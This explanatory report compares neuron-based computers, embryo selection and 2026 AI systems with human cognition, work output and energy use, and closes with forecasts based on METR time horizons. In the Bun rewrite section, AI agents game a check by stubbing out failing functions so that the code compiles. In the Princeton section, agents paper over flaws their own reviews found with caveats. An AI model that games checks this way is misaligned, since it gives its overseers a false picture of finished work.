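In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes a character that wandered through corridors, fired at enemies and often died. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had connected the neurons to the game during a hackathon that Cortical Labs organised with Stanford University.

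Cole's system uses much more software than the Pong experiment did. *doom-neuron*, which Cole posted as SeanCole02, describes an artificial network, the encoder, that reads the screen and chooses which electrodes to pulse, how fast and how strongly. The neurons respond, and a second program, the decoder, chooses an action from weighted sums of their spike counts. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the encoder, and by default the decoder too, while the neurons receive feedback pulses. Learning could therefore happen in the living neurons or in either of the two programs.

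To test what the neurons contributed, Cole replaced their spikes with zeros or random numbers, and the system stopped learning. Scientific American adds that the combined system did better than the algorithm alone. The system was almost bound to stop learning in the replacement test, because the decoder has nothing to act on when its weights are multiplied by zero, and random spikes carry no information about the screen. The test shows that useful information passed through the cells, but not that the cells learned, since a culture that always responded to a given pulse pattern in the same way would have produced the same result.

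Cole's better evidence is that the score still improved after the encoder was frozen. Either the neurons or the decoder could explain this improvement, and Cole does not report freezing both programs at once. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, was more sceptical, citing Cole's remark that the decoder tends to take over the decisions. That remark concerns an optional, more complex decoder, while the video used the simple one. Buntz is still right that nobody has shown that the neurons control the game. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing both the encoder and the decoder during each trial, so their experiment is stronger evidence of learning in living cells.

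### Organoids and reservoir computing

Some researchers use neurons for reservoir computing, in which a network turns incoming signals into complicated patterns of activity and only a simple program that reads those patterns has to learn. The network can be anything that responds in a rich and repeatable way and briefly retains earlier signals. In 2023, Feng Guo of Indiana University Bloomington and colleagues used organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of brain cells, as the network in a computing system called Brainoware.

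A group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln has applied reservoir computing to Cortical Labs' machine. According to Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü*, a Turkish news report, the group took a few minutes to train the system to play Mario Kart, while teaching the neurons themselves could take several days. In unpublished work, the system could still play the game after training on other tasks. Such retention would be useful because the Pong cultures forgot everything between sessions. However, a reservoir system can store what it has learned in ordinary software, so keeping a skill may require only that the neurons keep responding in the same way.

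### The CL1 and the Singapore rack

Cortical Labs began selling its computer, the CL1, in 2025, and it costs $35,000 (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, 2026). Each unit combines a neuron culture on an electrode chip with the equipment that keeps it alive and the electronics that connect it to software. The neurons grow for about three months before they are ready for use, then last up to six months. The life support is not yet fully automatic, and in three of Zhou and colleagues' four groups of cultures, staff changed the fluid by hand every day.

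Sources give either 200,000 or 800,000 neurons per unit. Both may be right, because Scientific American says a unit can hold about 800,000, while Zhou and colleagues started their mixed cultures with 200,000.

On 6 August 2026, the National University of Singapore's medical school (NUS Medicine, 2026) showed a rack of 20 CL1 units that it had set up with Cortical Labs and the data-centre operator DayOne. The school calls the rack a prototype biological data centre and says it shows a way to expand AI capacity using less power. TechSpot reports plans for 120 units in Melbourne and up to 1,000 in Singapore.

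In Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, Cortical Labs puts each unit at about 25 watts, close to the median of 22.7 that Zhou and colleagues measured across 67 units. The power per neuron is then:

- CL1 with 800,000 neurons: 25 ÷ 800,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ watts
- CL1 with 200,000 neurons: 25 ÷ 200,000 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ watts
- human brain: 20 ÷ 86 billion = 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts

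A CL1 therefore uses between 130,000 and 540,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain. Almost all of that power must go to life support and electronics, because 800,000 cultured cells would use only about 0.2 milliwatts if they need as much energy as those in a brain. TechSpot reports that Cortical Labs' chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, said the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, but that could be true only of the cells. A brain also needs a body to keep it alive, but a whole human body runs on about 100 watts, which is still only about 10⁻⁹ watts per neuron.

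A rack of 20 units at 25 watts each draws 500 watts, less than a quarter of what one NVIDIA Rubin chip uses. But its 16 million neurons are only 0.02 per cent of the number in a human brain. Even if the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, and cultured neurons do as much as those in a brain, the rack would perform about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule. Rubin performs over 40 times as many on 16-bit numbers. Zhou and colleagues reject such conversions because nobody knows how a culture computes, but they expect fair comparisons to become possible later. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) points out that nobody has published a benchmark comparing the rack with ordinary servers.

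Larger cultures could share the same life support, so power per neuron should fall. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take at least 107,000 of today's units, which would cost about $3.8 billion and use 2.7 megawatts. The cultures would remain separate instead of forming a brain, and the owner would have to replace every one twice a year. They are also mortal in Hinton's sense, because nobody can read out what one culture has learned and load it into its successor.

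Cultured neurons would become a serious competitor to chips if they could match them on a task that customers pay for, at a lower total cost, including the power for life support and the supporting computer. They would also have to keep the skill for months and pass it on cheaply to the next culture. Chong sees the best prospects in fields where data is scarce, such as drug discovery and robotics. There they would compete with models already trained on a lot of other data, which are much harder to beat than an algorithm that starts from nothing.

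### Hsu's case for genetic selection

Other proposals would improve the brains people are born with. In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, physicist Stephen Hsu argues that human intelligence will advance alongside machines. Thousands of genetic variants each slightly affect cognitive ability, and everyone carries a mixture of favourable and unfavourable ones. Hsu estimates that improving all of them at once would raise ability by about 100 standard deviations, to an IQ above 1,000.

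A simple model shows where such a number can come from. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome matter equally, and that a person has an even chance of a favourable variant at each:

- average number of favourable variants = 5,000
- standard deviation = ½ × √10,000 = 50
- a person with all 10,000 = (10,000 − 5,000) ÷ 50 = 100 standard deviations above average

The model shows how much unused genetic variation there could be, but it assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the intelligence of anyone who has ever lived. A variant that helps an ordinary brain may do nothing in an extraordinary one, or may cause harm when combined with other variants. An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because the scale only ranks people against each other.

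In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made a more practical estimate for parents who use in vitro fertilisation and choose the embryo with the best predicted score. The expected gain is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted scores, multiplied by how far the best of them is likely to be above average. Bostrom's figures imply a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, which requires a genetic test that explains about half of the variation in IQ. The last column repeats the calculation for a test that explains 5 per cent:

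| Embryos to choose from | Bostrom's estimate of the gain | Gain with a 5 per cent test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |

Increasing the number of embryos from 10 to 100 adds only about 7 points, even with the better test. Repeating the selection works better. Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo in ten for five generations would add at most about 65 points.

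### A generation against the pace of hardware

If a generation takes 25 years, those five generations take 125 years. In a single generation, the price-performance of AI chips would improve about 20,000-fold at Epoch AI's recent rate of 49 per cent a year, or about 1,000-fold at the slower rate it found for earlier graphics processors. Neither rate is sure to last that long, and these gains are not in the same units as IQ points. A child from an embryo that parents select in December 2026 will turn 25 in 2052, the year of Cotra's original median for transformative AI. The child will be about nine in 2036, the end of Hinton's latest range for AI that is smarter than people.

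Hsu recognised that altering a species one generation at a time looks slower than improving a machine, but gave two reasons why the difference might be smaller than it seems. Ethical limits might slow experiments on machines once they reach human level, and researchers might need to be more intelligent to understand AI well enough to keep improving it. So far the evidence is against the second reason, because developers have greatly improved their models with more computing power, more data and new training methods while still understanding little of how the models work inside.

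Genetic selection also faces practical problems. Hsu expected the prediction of complex traits to improve suddenly once studies reached about a million genomes. Genetic studies of education, which use years of schooling as a rough substitute for ability, have since passed that size, but the resulting genetic tests still explain far less than half of the variation in schooling. Part of what they explain reflects the homes that parents provide, which does not help in choosing between embryos of the same couple. Few couples produce close to 100 embryos, and a variant that raises test scores may also raise the risk of disease. Editing genes would avoid the need for many embryos, but doctors would have to find the variants that cause the differences and change many of them safely.

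Bostrom described how scientists could speed up genetic selection by turning stem cells from a selected embryo into eggs and sperm, combining them into new embryos and selecting again. This would allow several generations of selection in a laboratory before anyone is born. The method would require a reliable way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Bostrom still thought machines had far more potential in the end.

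The most persuasive result would be to find that children from selected embryos measurably and greatly outperform their unselected siblings, and to have a safe way to repeat the selection in the laboratory. Even then, the children would need about twenty years to grow up, so they could compete with machines or help design them only if AI progress slowed for decades.

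## AI systems of 2026 measured against people

AI systems already do work that employers pay people for, so the two can be compared by what they finish, how long they take and how much they cost. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and completed in weeks programming jobs that engineers expected to take a team a year or more. They did much worse at research that had no clear test of success.

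| Task | Human baseline | AI result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | open for about 90 years | solved | 88 hours, plus 17 for checking | millions of dollars |
| Riemann hypothesis | open for 167 years | proved | about six weeks, with one mathematician | not published |
| About 4,000 open problems | unsolved, many for decades | 372 solved | about 3 hours of reasoning per solution | not published |
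| Translating Bun into another language | 3 engineers for a year (estimate) | finished, with 19 known new faults | 11 days | $165,000, plus one engineer |
| Rewriting GitHub Copilot's runtime | a team for one or two years (estimate) | finished | 14.5 weeks | $120,000, plus three weeks of one engineer |
| OpenAI research tasks | 2 to 4 hours each (estimate) | 46 per cent completed | not published | not published per task |
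| Two open-ended research projects | months of work by the original authors | both papers rejected | 6 days | thousands of dollars |

### Mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company ran many copies of an unreleased model as agents that could write and run programs, search a stored version of the internet and message one another.

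OpenAI's researchers had some groups of agents work on versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that require a proof and others on versions that require a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and shared the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

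The agents produced about 130 billion tokens in solving the problem. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison priced the 300 billion tokens that the agents used on all the problems they tried at $15 million, using GPT-6 Astra's public rates. The same rates give:

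- 130 billion tokens ÷ 10,000 agents = 13 million tokens each
- 13 million tokens ÷ 88 hours = about 41 tokens a second
- 130 billion tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million

A person who thought one word a second for 16 hours a day would think 840 million words in a 40-year career. The agents produced roughly 100 billion words, equivalent to more than a hundred such careers. Mathematicians may also have spent more than a hundred careers on the problem since the 1930s without solving it, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were less efficient.

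The 88-hour figure may also exclude some human help. OpenAI began after hearing rumours about the work of Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was public, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products improved its models. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which needs no outside force.

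On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge chose which avenues to explore, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He acknowledged that Claude had far surpassed him by the final stages. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, two groups of Lean specialists declared "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

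Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a proof written without AI months before Alpöge's. Mathematicians are still working through the 900-page draft. If it is correct, the best human result on the problem came first and is as good as the best machine result. A specialist can also read it, whereas Alpöge does not yet understand all of his own proof.

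OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a better idea of the success rate, because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that agents solved at least 372 of about 4,000, or 9 per cent. Each solution took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. If the failed attempts used as much computing, the total was equivalent to about 32 hours of reasoning per problem solved. OpenAI has not said which problems its agents failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell whether the failures have anything in common.

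*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release included 90 of the 500 most important open problems by one ranking. Computers have checked the proofs of 127 of the 372. The rest are less certain, and OpenAI has withdrawn three of the original 722 manuscripts. *Slopocalypse*, a hostile post on a Columbia University mathematics site, states that some of the proofs are wrong. Even so, the 127 would be an extraordinary output for any human institution.

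Mathematical solutions can be cheap when a model finds them easily. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to solve ten earlier problems would cost about $2,000, or $200 each. The estimate excludes the time people spent preparing the manuscripts with the model's help.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026 by the LessWrong writer djbinder, reports that 32 of the 100 open problems mathematicians discuss most had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI systems and the people who direct them now solve problems that have already been stated many times faster than the whole profession did before.

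Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and try to understand why the answers are true. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, wrote a letter saying that AI companies were closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics and would apply even if every proof were correct. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter.

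It is harder to judge whether the machines have new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version mostly combined familiar ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together. His first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof was that it works quite differently, but it will take months of reading to find out how.

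### Software

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Claude took 11 days to translate the original 535,496 lines. He thought the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and that his company would never have spared them.

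Sumner spent three hours working out rules for translating code from one language to the other, and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy wrote the code, two or more others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, because Sumner found that the copy that had written the code was biased toward getting it accepted.

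The agents made mistakes that a competent engineer would avoid. Some used commands that interfered with one another's work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He fixed such problems by changing the instructions for all the agents instead of editing the code by hand. The finished version passed every existing test on six platforms, with more than a million individual checks. It still introduced 19 known bugs, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. His team has fixed them all, and the new version also corrects 128 bugs in the old one.

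The machine's advantage was much larger in time than in money. Suppose an engineer costs $250,000 a year:

- three engineers for a year: $750,000
- tokens at public prices, $165,000, plus 11 days of one engineer, about $11,000: $176,000
- saving in money: about 4-fold
- saving in calendar time: about 33-fold

Sumner estimated the human effort himself, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. But even if his estimate was twice the true figure, the machine would still have cost about half as much as people.

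GitHub's rewrite was larger and more gradual. The company moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did most of the work with support from a team. His article *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) states that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by his accounting, it took $120,000 in tokens and about three weeks of his own time. He estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports a duration of about 14.5 weeks and 128 separate sets of changes, with human review. The tokens cost about 15 cents per line of new code, compared with roughly 21 cents for Bun.

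Software rewrites suit AI agents unusually well. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program serves as a specification, so an agent can check its work against it. With a new product, nobody knows at the start which functions it needs or how it should feel to use. Even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss the old program's undocumented behaviour.

An earlier comparison favoured people on everyday changes to existing software. Microsoft found that reviewers of dotnet/runtime, one of its open-source projects, accepted 87.1 per cent of the changes proposed by its staff, 79.7 per cent of those from outside volunteers and 67.9 per cent of those from the Copilot agent, not counting changes still undecided. This was not a controlled experiment, because maintainers chose which jobs to give the agent. A rejected change also wastes less human work when a machine wrote it, though reviewing it takes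 a person just as long.

### Research work

AI companies also measure how much of their own research their models can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work, as OpenAI's figures and those in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) show:

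| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The 25 per cent figure is surprising given the two rewrites, since all three involve writing code. One difference is that Sumner and Toub had complete programs to copy and could step in when something went wrong, while OpenAI counted only what agents finished alone.

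These percentages have no proper human baseline, because OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person but did not give people the same tasks and count how many they completed unaided. The improvement since March is also hard to interpret. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Researchers did delegate more. In October each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

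Infobae does report one comparison between a model and a person. OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its newest internal model, or with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. All but one chose the new model. But they were judging its value as an assistant, and an assistant can be very useful even if it often fails. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

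People still supplied most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people, though one interviewee had no confidence that the human lead would last.

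The best test of open-ended research came from a team based at Princeton. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the team worked with researchers who had written two AI papers but not yet published them, so no model could have seen the results. The team gave agents each paper's main question, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. These researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

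The agents' behaviour, recorded in their logs, may explain this. They proposed research directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews identified the problems that the experts would later raise, they added caveats instead of doing new work. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for running models unspent, so more computing power would not have helped much unless they had also learned to use it.

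Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the result fits Epoch AI's November test, in which no model met the standard the organisation sets for its staff. It also fits the results in mathematics. A computer can check a proof or a rewrite, so an agent can fail and try again thousands of times, but the Princeton team's agents had to judge for themselves whether an idea was promising.

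### Where people may still lead

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 lists several other gaps, which R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) summarises:

| Test | Best AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 93% | 81.2%, experts |
| Questions that require work with scientific papers (PaperArena) | 38.8% | 83.5%, PhD experts |
| Reading a clock with hands (ClockBench) | 50.1% | 90.1% |

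The best systems also scored below 20 per cent at reproducing the results of astrophysics papers. These figures are for models from before the summer of 2026, and newer ones may have closed some of the gaps. They still show that a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on another, whereas almost any adult who could answer the science questions could also read the clock.

Models can also fail on simple problems that resemble familiar ones. In February 2026 people began asking them whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Of 53 models that the company Opper tested, 42 recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. A later study of six open models found that the short distance influenced their answers 8.7 to 38 times as much as the purpose of the trip did. IBM offered another explanation, that the question is ambiguous about what the person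 wants. The question is so well known that it will soon be in the training data, so a correct answer from a newer model would be little evidence that it can handle unfamiliar questions.

People still need far less language than AI systems do to learn a language. Children can learn one from fewer than 100 million words, according to Warstadt and colleagues, who in 2023 organised the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on no more words than a child might hear. NVIDIA's projection is for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, a million for each of those 100 million words.

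Part of this difference arises because the model learns much more. A child who has heard 100 million words can hold a conversation but cannot discuss tax law in twenty languages. In the BabyLM contest, the winning models did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words, so basic grammar does not seem to require that much text. Broad knowledge and the ability to reason at length may require it. Most children can eventually learn a profession, but nobody has trained a model that can do so after seeing only as much language as a child hears.

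Sample efficiency also matters after training, when a person or a model starts a new job. A new employee usually changes how he or she works after a few critical comments, but the agents in the Princeton experiment mostly did not change after receiving such comments. Sumner's agents changed their behaviour only because he rewrote their instructions.

All of this work takes place on a screen. Physical work is harder to compare, because a robot cannot try a movement a thousand times in a second, and simulations that allow faster practice never reproduce friction and contact exactly. In 2019 OpenAI used simulated practice equivalent to about 13,000 years to teach a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, while an ordinary program worked out which moves to make. The hand solved the cube in 60 per cent of attempts from an easier starting position and 20 per cent from the hardest. A person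 can learn to solve one with a single hand in weeks. Robots have improved a great deal since 2019, but success at proving theorems or rewriting software is not evidence of how well they handle objects.

### Energy for one finished task

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*, compared the emissions of people and AI systems writing a page of text. They assumed that a person writes about 300 words an hour, and assigned the writer the total emissions of an average resident of the country over the time spent writing. For AI, they included a share of the emissions from training. By this method, AI produced 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page.

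The writer would have eaten, travelled and heated a home anyway, so the method exaggerates the resources that human writing takes. A stricter count includes only the energy the body uses while writing. Writing 250 words at that speed takes 50 minutes, during which the brain uses about 17 watt-hours and the whole body about 83. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours. If one prompt produces an acceptable page, the machine still uses only about one-seventieth of the energy the brain does.

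The result is very different for a long job such as the translation of Bun. Anthropic has not published the energy used, but the bill gives a rough upper limit. Suppose all of it had paid for time on Rubin chips, at $3.57 an hour and 2.5 kilowatts each:

- $165,000 ÷ $3.57 = about 46,000 chip-hours
- 46,000 hours × 2.5 kilowatts = about 116,000 kilowatt-hours

The true figure is probably well below this, since the price also has to cover staff, training and profit. The table compares the upper limit with Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year, at 2,000 working hours each:

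| What counts on the human side | Energy (kWh) | Machine's upper limit, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Three brains, working hours only | 120 | 970 |
| Three whole bodies, working hours only | 600 | 190 |
| Three whole bodies, all year | 2,600 | 44 |
| All the energy three average Americans use in a year | 240,000 | 0.5 |

The last row includes the fuel burned to produce electricity, while the machine's figure is for electricity alone. A gas power station burns about two units of fuel for each unit of electricity, so the two sides are about equal when measured the same way.

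The right row depends on the question. The first is suitable for comparing tissue with silicon. Probably none of them is suitable for judging whether the machine saves energy, because the engineers' bodies use energy whether or not they do this job, and the machine's consumption is added to that.

Including the energy used for training can also change the answer. At Rubin's efficiency and 20 per cent utilisation, the 5 × 10²⁶ operations behind Grok 4 would take about 400 million kilowatt-hours, thousands of times the upper limit for the translation. If that training served only one such job, the machine would do worse than a person on every measure. Spread over a million jobs of the same size, it would add 400 kilowatt-hours to each. An engineer's body uses about 22,000 kilowatt-hours in the 25 years before he or she is fully trained, or 550 for each year of a 40-year career. Every new engineer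 needs that energy again, whereas a trained model can be copied without repeating the training.

By the same conversion, the $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes corresponds to at most 4.6 million kilowatt-hours. A mathematician's brain uses about 40 kilowatt-hours in a working year, so the agents may have used as much energy as mathematicians' brains would in 114,000 working years. People could have used less energy than the agents if they had found the proof in less time than that.

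## Forecasts of 2026 made without measuring the brain

Most people who forecast when machines will surpass people no longer estimate how much computing a brain does. They extend trends in what AI systems can do, estimate how much AI is speeding up its own development, or survey experts. They use the brain only as a benchmark, measured by the hours a person needs for a task or the quality of a professional's work. Forecasts made in 2026 give dates from 2027 to 2050 or later for machines surpassing people at most mental work. Forecasters are often predicting different events, but that explains only part of the range.

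### METR's time horizon

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers proposed rating an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a stated rate of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

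- METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
- An AI agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times.
- METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
- The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

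The curve can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 12 hours. At an 80 per cent success rate, the record in April 2026 was only 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If one model had both figures, b would be 2/3, and the model would still fail about one ten-minute task in eighteen.

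A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having even odds on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

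| Model | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 30 seconds |
| o3 (April 2025) | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about a working week |

METR has changed its set of tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

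The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing that went to reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so once that share was large. The slowdown has not appeared yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's newest results, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

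### Extending the line

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, these take 20 months. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths and for the older doubling time:

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Date, doubling every 3.6 months | Date, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
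| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | early 2030 | spring 2033 |

Requiring 80 per cent success would delay every date in the faster column by about 11 months, if the 80 per cent horizon remains one-eighth as long as the 50 per cent one. The doubling time therefore matters more than the success rate, at least up to 80 per cent. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

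The measurements are weakest for the long tasks that matter most to this forecast. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. Its November set includes longer tasks, but Faisal describes their human completion times as estimates. METR's human testers also start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would. A professional who knows the project would finish sooner, so the published horizons are probably too long to compare with experienced staff.

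METR also excludes work that people could easily divide among themselves. Sumner estimated the translation of Bun at three engineer-years, but it is not evidence of a 6,000-hour horizon, because dozens of copies of Claude could work on separate files.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly allow automatic scoring. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that real work is far harder for AI than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks, at two task lengths in March and October, allow a rough check. Fitting METR's type of curve to them gives:

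- March: a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes
- October: about 2.2 hours
- growth: 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months

So the horizon on OpenAI's own work is about one-eighteenth of a working week, and it is growing more slowly than METR's. Naam is right about both. But even this slower line would reach a working year around the end of 2030, only two and a half years after the date from METR's figures. (The fit is very rough, because it uses two points for each month and the mix of tasks may have changed.)

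It is also unclear how long a task machines would have to complete to count as matching people. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used to base its forecasts of automated programming on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would let a company do without its programmers, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about whether horizons should grow faster as models approach that level. METR fits a steady exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. That is a good reason to choose the exponential, but it doesn't rule out a later change of pace.

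### Is AI speeding up its own development?

From August to October 2026, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3 times.

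The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems. Anthropic had therefore made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

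Anthropic's employees feel a much larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the ratings were accurate, the work as a whole might only go twice as fast, as it would if AI made 55 per cent of it 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged.

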